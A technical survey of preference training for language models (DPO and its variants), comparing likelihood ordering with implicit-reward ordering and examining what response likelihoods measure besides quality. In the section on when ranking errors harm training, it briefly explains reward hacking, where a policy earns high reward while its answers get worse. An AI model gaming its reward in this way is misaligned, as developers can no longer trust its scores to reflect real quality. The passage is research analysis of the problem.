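The 10% figure comes from that single run, but Chen and colleagues report the same general pattern for all three models. The base version of Pythia 2.8B orders about 53% of HH-RLHF training pairs wrongly, so correcting a tenth of them would raise its ranking accuracy by only about five points, or less if training also reversed some correct orderings. This helps explain why Zephyr and Tülu 2 scored almost the same before and after DPO.

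In the version with the lowest validation loss, the correctly ordered pairs tended to be those the reference model had already ordered correctly. Pairs with a large $c$ were much longer than the others, as expected, since a log-ratio is a sum over tokens and small differences add up. In the easy pairs, the preferred response was usually clearly better. The raters' verdict may therefore have been doubtful on some of the pairs that DPO fails to reverse.

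All of these runs used one dataset, whose preferences are hard to predict from likelihoods. The results of Liu and colleagues on UltraFeedback allow a rough comparison. Their Mistral 7B's gain in ranking accuracy at $\beta = 0.1$ implies that training corrected at least 11% of the held-out pairs the model had misranked, which is close to the Pythia result. At $\beta = 0.005$, the gain implies at least 48%. DPO can therefore reverse many orderings when $\beta$ is small enough, though it reverses few at the usual settings.

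### Fading updates and a proposed correction

A better reference model still leaves many ordering errors for preference training to correct. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed the likelihood ordering of every pair in UltraFeedback's training split under three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a model further tuned on preferences with SimPO. The better models made fewer errors, but even the SimPO model gave the dispreferred response the higher likelihood on about 45% of pairs. SimPO trains on length-normalised likelihoods, while Yuan and colleagues measured plain sequence likelihoods, so differences in length may account for some of these remaining errors.

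They call a preference pair pessimistic when the reference model favours the dispreferred response. On these pairs, DPO weakens its updates once the model has improved on the reference model, even if the order is still wrong. They call this premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 3 nats, and training has reduced this lead to 1 nat. The gain is 2 nats, so DPO scales its update by $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12. If the loss used only the model's own log-ratio, the factor would be $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73.

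Their correction, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes one term. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the trained model's log-ratio in favour of the preferred response and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's. DPO's loss uses the difference $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the gain. HyPO uses

$$\Delta_\theta - \max\{0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}.$$

HyPO changes nothing when the reference model orders the pair correctly. When the reference model orders the pair wrongly, HyPO treats the reference model as neutral, so the loss falls below 0.693 only once the trained model orders the pair correctly.

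Yuan and colleagues compared DPO and HyPO, starting both from the same instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and using the same data and settings. After training, the DPO model ordered 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly and the HyPO model 60.4%. Adding a term to DPO that directly raises the likelihood of preferred responses increased DPO's accuracy only to 56.3%. An automated judge chose HyPO's responses over DPO's 55.9% of the time.

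The correction helps, but it leaves about 40% of pairs in the wrong order. One reason may be that fading was mild in this comparison, which used a $\beta$ of 0.01. On a pair with $c = 50$, DPO's update factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.38 by the time the order changed, while HyPO's would fall from 0.62 to 0.5. HyPO's factor would be larger throughout, but by no more than about a third.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the full version of HyPO improves on DPO's benchmark win rates by an average of 41.2% in relative terms. Besides the one-term change, this version uses a better reference model and a fixed margin that the preferred response must exceed. In their tests on Llama 3, it beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for the one-term change alone.

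HyPO also depends on the labels being right. If raters chose the worse response and the reference model correctly assigns the better one a higher likelihood, DPO's weak updates limit the damage, whereas HyPO keeps training the model toward the mistaken label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Yang and colleagues studied the same problem by making the reference model worse. They took 20, 30 or 40% of the dataset, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to imitate the dispreferred responses in that part, and used the result as both the starting point and the reference for DPO on the rest. The share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 53% to 60% across the three conditions. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0%. Their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), scored 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3% from the same starting models. DPO evidently recovers badly from a poor starting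 model, but its scores don't fall steadily as the reference model gets worse, so the number of wrongly ordered pairs can't be the whole explanation.

It is also unclear why CPO does better. Its loss subtracts from $\beta g$ a margin whose formula includes the reciprocal of each response's likelihood. For two 100-token responses in which every token has probability 0.8, the margin would be over two billion at the setting Yang and colleagues used. No model could reach that margin, so the experiments presumably used some other quantity, perhaps a length-normalised one. When Yang and colleagues replaced CPO with a clipped reference much like HyPO's, on an uncorrupted model, the adjusted win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. CPO's advantage may therefore come largely from something other than its treatment of wrongly ordered pairs.

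### Whether the wrong order is a defect

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO as another way to optimise the RLHF objective. Yang and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent only under a hidden assumption, namely that the optimal RLHF model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood on every pair. In the notation used here, the assumption is

$$\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta} > c.$$

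The optimal model orders a pair correctly under this same condition. Yang and colleagues conclude that when the condition fails, RLHF optimizes for true alignment with human preferences, while DPO optimizes only for an advantage over the reference model. DPO can then get stuck in what they call an undesirable solution space, where models have improved on the reference model but still order the pair wrongly.

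The assumption reportedly fails on 45.5% of pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, but this figure depends on how the rewards were scaled. The average correction from the rewards was only 0.20 nats, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would then split 50.5 to 49.5, which is almost no preference. If three in four raters agreed on each pair, the correction would be 11 nats, and the assumption would still fail on about 37% of pairs, assuming the reference log-ratios are roughly normally distributed. If nine in ten agreed, it would fail on about 28%.

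One strong objection to Yang and colleagues' conclusion concerns a step in the derivation of DPO, which replaces a difference in rewards with $\beta$ times the gain of the optimal model. This substitution is valid whether or not the optimal model orders the pair correctly. Yang and colleagues grant this in their appendix, writing that it "holds regardless of the sign" of the optimal model's log-ratio, but they maintain that the assumption of correct ordering is needed for the two objectives to be equivalent.

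The other objection is that RLHF doesn't guarantee a correct order either. Where the assumption fails, even the optimal RLHF model ranks the dispreferred response higher, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. That model has improved on the reference model without correcting the order, so it belongs to the undesirable space as they define it. They describe this outcome as the best compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model. But RLHF and DPO share an objective, so if this is the best compromise for RLHF, a DPO model with the same outcome has also met that objective.

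What does separate the two methods is the form of the labels. Suppose 75% of all possible raters prefer $y_w$, and the dataset records votes both ways in that proportion. The average DPO loss on the pair is then

$$-0.75\log\sigma(\beta g) - 0.25\log\sigma(-\beta g).$$

The average DPO loss is smallest when $\sigma(\beta g) = 0.75$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means a gain of 11 nats, the same gain as in the optimal RLHF model. If the reference model favours $y_l$ by 20 nats, both methods therefore leave $y_l$ ahead, and correcting the order would raise the average DPO loss from 0.562 to 0.627. With graded preferences of this kind, DPO and RLHF agree whatever the value of $c$, and the optimal solution to the problem they both solve can keep the wrong order.

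Suppose the dataset contains a single vote for $y_w$. The loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$, keeps falling as the gain grows, so perfect training would push the gain past any value of $c$ and correct every ordering. The optimal RLHF model for the true rewards would still have a gain of 11 nats, so the two methods disagree. But they disagree just as much on a pair that the reference model already orders correctly, where the assumption holds. The table gives the best gain under each method at $\beta = 0.1$, and none of the entries depends on $c$.

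| True preference | Labels in the dataset | Best gain for DPO | Best gain for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% prefer $y_w$ | Votes both ways, in proportion | 11 nats | 11 nats |
| 75% prefer $y_w$ | One vote for $y_w$ | Unlimited | 11 nats |
| Everyone prefers $y_w$ | One vote for $y_w$ | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Yang and colleagues use both kinds of label in their proof. They argue that the methods agree when the assumption holds by treating the optimal RLHF model as the best fit to graded Bradley-Terry preferences. For the case where the assumption fails, they switch to a label that always favours $y_w$ and argue that the methods disagree because a larger gain would lower the loss. But a larger gain would also lower that loss if the assumption held. With one kind of label throughout, the assumption makes no difference to whether the methods agree.

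Most preference datasets record one verdict per pair, so the middle row of the table is often the realistic one. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a single rater's choice as evidence that everyone would agree. In a large dataset, though, similar pairs will have received opposite verdicts, and a model that can't memorise each pair has to fit a compromise between them, which in effect restores some of the grading.

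Whether the wrong order is a defect therefore depends on what DPO is for. DPO is a poor method for making likelihoods rank responses correctly. But if the goal is to optimize the RLHF objective, it should leave some pairs in the wrong order, because raters' agreement on them is too weak to outweigh the reference model. This doesn't justify all the errors in practice, since training usually stops far short of the optimum on either kind of label.

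### What a low loss guarantees

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask more generally whether reducing the loss in preference training reliably reduces the number of misordered pairs. Their analysis covers any method that scores each response and trains on differences between scores. For DPO the score is the implicit reward, so a pair is misordered when the dispreferred response has the higher implicit reward, regardless of which response is more likely.

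The number of misordered pairs is hard to minimise directly because it changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss. The substitute is called consistent if any model close to the lowest achievable loss is also close to the lowest achievable number of errors.

Mohri and Zhong prove that no useful guarantee of this kind exists for neural networks. They assume that some pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms, are so alike that every model in the class scores them almost equally. If a dataset contains only one such pair, a model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, and the best possible model, which separates them very slightly, has a loss just below that. The first model's loss can be arbitrarily close to the optimum, yet under their convention for ties, it gets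 100% of the dataset wrong.

This is a worst-case result, driven by pairs whose order hardly matters. Mohri and Zhong write in their abstract that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but this is true only of the excess over the lowest achievable loss, not of the loss itself. Any pair that the implicit reward misorders has a loss of at least 0.693, so if the average DPO loss is 0.1, the implicit reward can misorder at most 14% of pairs. A low loss does not limit how many pairs the model misorders by likelihood. If $c$ is slightly above 50 on every pair, a model at $\beta = 0.1$ can have an average loss of 0.007 and order every pair wrongly by likelihood.

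Mohri and Zhong show that consistency does hold if the dataset is finite, every label is certain, no labels contradict each other, and the model can separate all the pairs and enlarge its score differences without limit. This is the case of all-or-nothing labels again, where the gains grow until they exceed every $c$, so the likelihood ordering eventually becomes correct too. But the result covers only the training pairs, and in the runs by Chen and colleagues, the validation loss began to rise long before training got that far.

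As a remedy, Mohri and Zhong propose subtracting a margin $m$ from $\beta g$ in the loss, so that the updates don't fade until the preferred response leads by a certain amount. In their version, SA-DPO, the margin is larger for responses that differ more in meaning. On Qwen2.5 7B, the preferred response exceeded a target margin in 72.3% of test pairs with SA-DPO and in 58.0% with DPO.

A margin $m$ helps to reverse a likelihood ordering only if it is large enough to offset the reference model's error, $c$. At the point where the order changes, the update factor is $\sigma(m - \beta c)$, which is at least 0.5 only when $m \ge \beta c$. SA-DPO bases its margin on the difference in meaning between two responses, which is a poor predictor of $c$, so it will give some badly misordered pairs too small a margin. HyPO is equivalent to setting $m = \beta c$ on every pair that the reference model orders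 wrongly, so its updates stay strong until the order reverses.

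## The implicit reward: a second ordering in the same model

A model tuned on preferences gives two orderings of the same responses, one by likelihood and one by implicit reward. A response's implicit reward depends on how much training has raised or lowered its likelihood relative to the reference model. Reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

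The two orderings can disagree on a single pair. The table gives log-likelihoods in nats, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Response | Reference model | Tuned model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −120 | −110 | +1.0 |
| Dispreferred | −100 | −104 | −0.4 |

The preferred response has an implicit reward 1.4 higher than the dispreferred one, which under the Bradley-Terry model means an 80% chance that a rater would choose it. But the tuned model still assigns the dispreferred response about 400 times the probability of the preferred one.

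The gain on this pair is 14 nats. Any positive gain is enough for the implicit reward to rank the preferred response higher, but the likelihood ordering requires a gain of 20 nats to do so. The opposite disagreement arises when the preferred response already had a higher likelihood and training shrinks that lead without reversing it.

### How often the orderings disagree

Meng and colleagues counted the disagreements on UltraFeedback's training pairs after DPO. In almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly, the dispreferred response had the higher average log-likelihood. The model had been trained on these pairs, so unfamiliar data can't explain the result.

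Their count uses length-normalised likelihoods, but the orderings also disagree often without normalisation. On held-out pairs, Liu and colleagues' DPO version of Mistral 7B scored about 22 percentage points higher by implicit reward than by likelihood, so its two orderings must differ on at least that share of the pairs.

SimPO avoids the disagreement by using the average log-likelihood, times a constant, as its reward. This complicates one of Meng and colleagues' comparisons, where SimPO has higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs. The two scores measure different things, because SimPO's is a length-normalised ranking accuracy and DPO's is based on how much the log-likelihoods have changed from the reference model.

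### Which ordering matters

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because software samples responses from the tuned model, not from the ratio between two models. Meng and colleagues similarly complain that DPO trains one quantity while generation depends on another.

This argument is weaker for off-policy pairs. In the example above, both responses have likelihoods below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the model will practically never write either. Their order affects generation only if it carries over to responses the model does write.

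The case for the implicit reward is that it isolates what preference training taught. A likelihood also reflects everything the model had learned before, such as which phrases are common, and dividing by the reference model's likelihood removes that part. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) includes a lemma that makes this precise. Call the implicit reward $\hat r$ and put it into the formula for the model that maximises the RLHF objective:

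$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Every tuned model is optimal for its own implicit reward, provided the reference model gives some probability to everything the tuned model can write. If the model came from perfect training on some other reward, the implicit reward equals that reward up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. But even a badly trained model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the implicit reward reflects what training did, whether or not raters would approve of it.

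In tests, DPO models judge given responses more accurately when the reference model is kept. In *RM-Bench* (2024), DPO models trained on four different preference datasets averaged 57.5 to 62.1% accuracy with the reference model and 44.6 to 54.4% without it. *RewardBench* (2024) found that removing the reference model clearly reduced accuracy across ten DPO models. It also describes a case in which using the wrong reference model, though it was similar to the right one, reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Computing an implicit reward therefore requires both the tuned model and its reference model.

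*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which scores the individual steps of a solution, provides a counterexample. Removing the reference model from both training and scoring did no harm. The suggested reason is that the reference model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, could already distinguish good steps from bad ones. If its ordering is already mostly right, the subtraction has little to correct.

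The same log-ratio can compare two models when neither is a tuned version of the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) treated the log-ratio between Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 as a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. They asked the models for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and scored every token in the shared vocabulary. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes.

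Christian and colleagues couldn't use the raw log-ratio for this, because it gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would write. Suppose one token's probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ and another's from 0.1 to 0.5. The log-ratios are 9.2 and 1.6, so the irrelevant token scores higher. They therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first score to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the second only to 0.48. This correction restores some of what Chen and colleagues value in likelihoods, since it gives almost no weight to changes that would never appear in the output. The plain log probabilities also showed the broader pattern behind this example, with Llama ranking words about achievement and independence relatively high and Gemma ranking words about relationships relatively high.

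### How well implicit rewards generalise

If the implicit reward captures what raters want, it should order new pairs correctly. Researchers usually compare it with an explicit reward model, the separate scoring network used in RLHF, which can learn from the same pairs with the same kind of loss.

In an early result on Reddit summaries, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found that the implicit reward had lower validation accuracy than the explicit reward model at all three model sizes, even though both were trained on the same data in the same order.

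Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the accuracy gap between the implicit and explicit rewards depended on the test data. They trained both kinds of reward on three datasets, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on five other datasets. Across all settings with shifted data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model that wrote the responses changed.

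They then used each reward to choose new training pairs for Gemma 2B. The model began this stage with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

Not every comparison favours explicit models. *RM-Bench* reports that DPO models beat explicit models trained on the same datasets, as long as the DPO models were scored with their reference model. But on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B DPO averaged 55.4%, against 62 to 70% for several explicit models. Those models also differ in their training data, which may explain part of the gap.

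### New wording and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They took six instruction-tuned models with one to eight billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and trained each as an explicit and as an implicit reward model. Both types fitted the 2,000 UltraFeedback training pairs almost perfectly.

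The test set had 200 further UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses and translated them into French and Spanish, which changed the tokens but kept the meaning. Three other test sets covered mathematics and code. The table gives average accuracies over the six models, with three training runs each.

| Test set | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
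| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward did better on every version of UltraFeedback, but the implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards rely more on the particular tokens in a response and so generalize poorly to new wording.

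These averages support that conclusion less clearly than they seem to. With paraphrasing, the explicit reward lost 6.5 points and the implicit one lost 6.7. With translation into French, the explicit reward lost 10.7 points and the implicit one only 3. Most of the gap between the two was already present on the original test set. Razin and colleagues reply that a held-out set already involves a mild change of wording, since its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different tokens.

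The second experiment gives stronger evidence. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit rewards both scored about 97% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Oddly, the implicit reward had done much better on those pairs after training on general chat.

They also built a small test in which only the wording could matter. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses always expressed agreement. Both rewards learned the original phrasings perfectly. When the test replaced "yes" and "sure" with "certainly" and "absolutely", and reworded the disagreeing responses in the same way, the explicit reward still scored 100%, but the implicit reward scored about 2%. A score that far below 50% means that training had reversed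 the order of the new phrasings, ranking disagreement above agreement. The test used only two new phrasings on each side, so it repeated a few comparisons across many prompts, though the result held for four models.

### Why particular tokens matter

An explicit reward model reads a score off the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers into which it has condensed the prompt and response. Write $h(x,y)$ for that representation. If training adjusts only the final scoring layer, one step on a preference pair changes the reward of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

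$$\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle.$$

This inner product is positive if the new response's representation is closer in direction to the preferred response's than to the dispreferred one's. Hidden representations tend to encode meaning, so a response that means the same as the preferred one usually gains reward, even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward is built from token probabilities, and tokens compete for probability. Suppose a model answers with one word, and training favours "yes" over "no". Again only the final layer changes. A training step then doubles the weight of "yes", halves that of "no" and rescales everything to sum to one:

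| Word | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.71 | × 1.43 |
| certainly | 0.20 | 0.14 | × 0.71 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.07 | × 0.36 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.07 | × 0.71 |

Training lowers the probability of "certainly", although it means the same as "yes". It lowers the probability of "nope" by exactly the same factor, so the two responses have equal implicit rewards and the model has learned nothing about their order. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for any one-token responses missing from the training data. The implicit reward's accuracy on these responses stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward can order them correctly if the hidden representations are suitable.

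With longer responses, the implicit reward can rank the worse response higher instead of tying the two. An update that favours one response tends to raise the reward of another response that shares its tokens, and can lower it where different tokens compete in similar contexts. The proofs assume that hidden representations stay fixed, but the experiments trained the whole network. When Razin and colleagues removed the reference model from training and scoring in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern stayed the same, which suggests that subtracting the reference model's log-probability isn't the cause.

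They also trained the models to say whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward scored 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback pairs and 66.7% on the paraphrases, well above the implicit reward, but only 49.7% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. A model's trained judgement can thus be more reliable than its likelihoods when the wording changes, but it isn't better on every task.

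### Recognising answers without producing them

Another proposed explanation for weak implicit rewards is that the same probabilities both score and generate responses. Learning to recognise good responses might therefore require learning to write them, which is often harder.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and a Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method quickly finds a Hamiltonian cycle in every large graph that has one.

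The researchers trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 graphs with ten points each. Every prompt listed the points and lines of a graph. The preferred response gave the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the dispreferred response gave them in an order that didn't. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward picked the valid cycle 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward picked it 98.0% of the time. The researchers then had the trained model write one answer for every graph in the training and test sets, and none of its answers was a correct cycle.

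An ordinary program can find a cycle through ten points almost at once, so the failure reflects what this model had learned, not the difficulty of the graphs. Random guessing would rarely succeed either, since in a graph with only one cycle, 20 of the 3.6 million possible orders are correct, or about one in 180,000. Sampling once per graph could also miss a success rate of a fraction of a percent. Even so, the model clearly recognised cycles far better than it produced them.

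A theorem explains how this is possible. Suppose a model's implicit reward for every correct response exceeds that for every incorrect one by at least a margin $\delta$. Its reward accuracy is then perfect on any pair of a correct and an incorrect response. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can exist even if its total probability of answering correctly satisfies

$$\pi_\theta(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

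The proof constructs the model by multiplying the likelihood of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and rescaling so that the likelihoods sum to one. The rescaling affects all responses equally, so the rewards of correct and incorrect responses differ by exactly $\delta$.

With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model answers correctly with probability 10⁻³⁰, the new model does so with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, and would still need on the order of 10²⁵ attempts to produce one correct answer. Any incorrect response with a likelihood of, say, 10⁻¹⁰ remains far more probable than every correct response, so a model can have perfect reward accuracy and a ranking accuracy of zero.

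The theorem proves only that such a model can exist, and the bound is useful only when $\delta/\beta$ is modest. The experiment used $\beta = 0.01$, so a margin of 1 would allow a factor of $e^{100}$, enough to raise a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to 1. But perfect accuracy needs only some positive margin, and a margin of 0.1 would reduce the factor to $e^{10}$. The experiment also shows that ordinary training can produce such a model. Having to generate as well as recognise therefore doesn't explain why implicit rewards generalise poorly.

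### When ranking errors harm training

Reward accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, but errors can have very different effects when a model trains on the reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study this for policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. They compare an imperfect reward with a true reward that measures what the developers want.

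In the simplest case they analyse, training changes the score behind each response's probability at the rate

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the average reward of the model's current responses. A response gains ground if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if the model already writes it often.

Some errors are therefore harmless. If a poor response gets a reward that is too high but still below the model's initial average, training will usually still make that response less likely. An error on a response that the model almost never writes also makes little difference. But a high reward for a bad response can lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores while its answers get worse. Even a middling reward for a bad response can delay learning if the model writes that response more often than the best one.

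More surprisingly, an error in the reward model can help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and probability 0.001, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.2, and all others have reward −1. The average reward is −0.638, so training pushes the mediocre response up about 176 times as strongly as the best one. The model may then concentrate on the mediocre response and stay there for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, only the best response is above average, and training moves toward it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large in a simplified model with a single prompt and exact updates.

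They used this analysis to develop a harm-aware version of the accuracy measure, which does not count a misordered pair as an error if the reward of the dispreferred response is below the average for the language model's own responses. To test it, they trained each of four language models with 13 different reward models, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. The revised measure usually predicted the improvement from training better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

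A reward's accuracy is thus a weak guide to how useful it will be for training. The implicit reward is less accurate on unfamiliar data, but that alone doesn't make it a worse training signal. The direct evidence that it is worse, from Lin and colleagues, comes from a single two-billion-parameter model.

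## What the likelihood of a response measures besides its quality

A plain likelihood, unlike the implicit reward, reflects everything a model learned before preference training, and much of that has little to do with whether a response is good.

### Length

Adding 50 tokens with an average probability of 0.5 to a response multiplies its likelihood by 0.5⁵⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and lowers its log-likelihood by 34.7 nats. That is about three times the 11 nats by which a three-to-one vote moves the optimal model at $\beta = 0.1$. Yet the added tokens may contain the explanation that made raters prefer the longer response.

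Length normalisation removes this penalty but introduces a bias towards predictable padding. Suppose the original response has 100 tokens and a length-normalised likelihood of 0.8. Adding 50 tokens of informative but less predictable text at 0.5 lowers the score to 0.68, whereas adding 50 tokens of stock phrases at 0.95 raises it to 0.85.

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, gives a separate reason to normalise by length. Many preference labels come from language models, which tend to rate long responses higher. If the labelling model's reward grows in proportion to length, dividing by length gives a reward per token, and a model trained on that learns less of the bias. Malladi admits to working backwards from normalisation to this argument, and it concerns biased labels rather than what a likelihood measures.

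Nobody samples texts in proportion to their normalised likelihood, because almost all of the samples would be gibberish. Suppose a sensible 100-token text scores 0.8 and a random string of the same length scores one in a million. The sensible text has 800,000 times the weight of the random string, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of that length, and nearly all are nonsense, so together they far outweigh the sensible texts. Normalised likelihoods are therefore useful only for choosing among responses that already exist.

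### Wording

A model divides the probability of an idea among all the ways of expressing it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what to use to submerge yourself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to sensible answers, but much of that goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option, so "puddle" can score higher than the rare phrase "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

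Their correction divides the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a neutral phrase from the same kind of task, such as "the answer is:":

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}.$$

"Whirlpool bath" is also improbable after the neutral phrase, so dividing by its probability there removes the penalty for its rarity. The implicit reward has the same form, but its denominator is the response's probability under an earlier model instead of its probability after a neutral phrase.

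The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, under three ways of scoring the same options.

| Dataset | Plain likelihood | Length-normalised | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

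Each rule gives the best score in some cases, and the choice of rule changes the score by up to 25 points. The correction helped on most of Holtzman and colleagues' datasets, but this doesn't prove that competition between wordings caused the original errors.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to calculate the most that such competition can matter. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45 and still lose. Listing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models. But accuracy didn't always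 improve, and it dropped substantially for OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, so wording was evidently not the only source of error.

This test can't rule out that something other than quality determines the likelihood ordering of a typical preference pair. Two full-length responses might each have a likelihood below 10⁻⁴⁵, which leaves nearly all the probability for other texts, including many paraphrases of both. A response that makes a common point can rank below one that makes a worse point because its wording is more unusual.

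### Who wrote the text

Text from another writer tends to be improbable even when it is good. If a source $q$ writes responses and a model $\pi$ scores them, the average negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the source's own writing is. The divergence measures how much the source's habits differ from the model's, and it lowers the expected log-likelihood further. At 0.1 nats per token, it adds up to 30 nats over 300 tokens. A single habit can lower the log-likelihood by several nats. If a tuned model opens almost every answer with "Sure" and gives "Well" a probability of 0.001, starting with "Well" lowers a response's log-likelihood by 6.9 nats at the first word.

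This equation has no term for quality. A source with little variety, such as a weak model that repeats stock phrases, can also score well despite the divergence. When the two responses in a pair come from different writers, their order may therefore mainly reflect which writer is more predictable to the model.

### Irrelevant tokens

Raters may reject a 300-token response for one false statement, but the response's log-likelihood is a sum over all 300 tokens, and chance variation in the others can outweigh the few tokens that make the statement false.

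*On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (Hsu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in models that continue recorded speech. Each test pair contrasts a consistent recording with one that changes suddenly, such as in the speaker or the background noise. The better models gave low probabilities to the tokens just after the change, but these tokens were too few to have much effect on the average over the whole recording. Whole-recording scores correlated at 0.64 with human ratings of the speech the models generated. Alternatives such as scoring only the half second after the change raised the correlation to 0.8. Two written responses rarely share a long opening and then diverge at one known point, so this remedy doesn't carry over to most preference pairs.

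### The most probable response is often a bad one

Researchers in machine translation found early on that a model's most probable output is often bad, which it wouldn't be if likelihood measured quality. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Each added token lowers the likelihood, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The usual approximate search scored 30.3 because it failed to find these bad but more probable translations.

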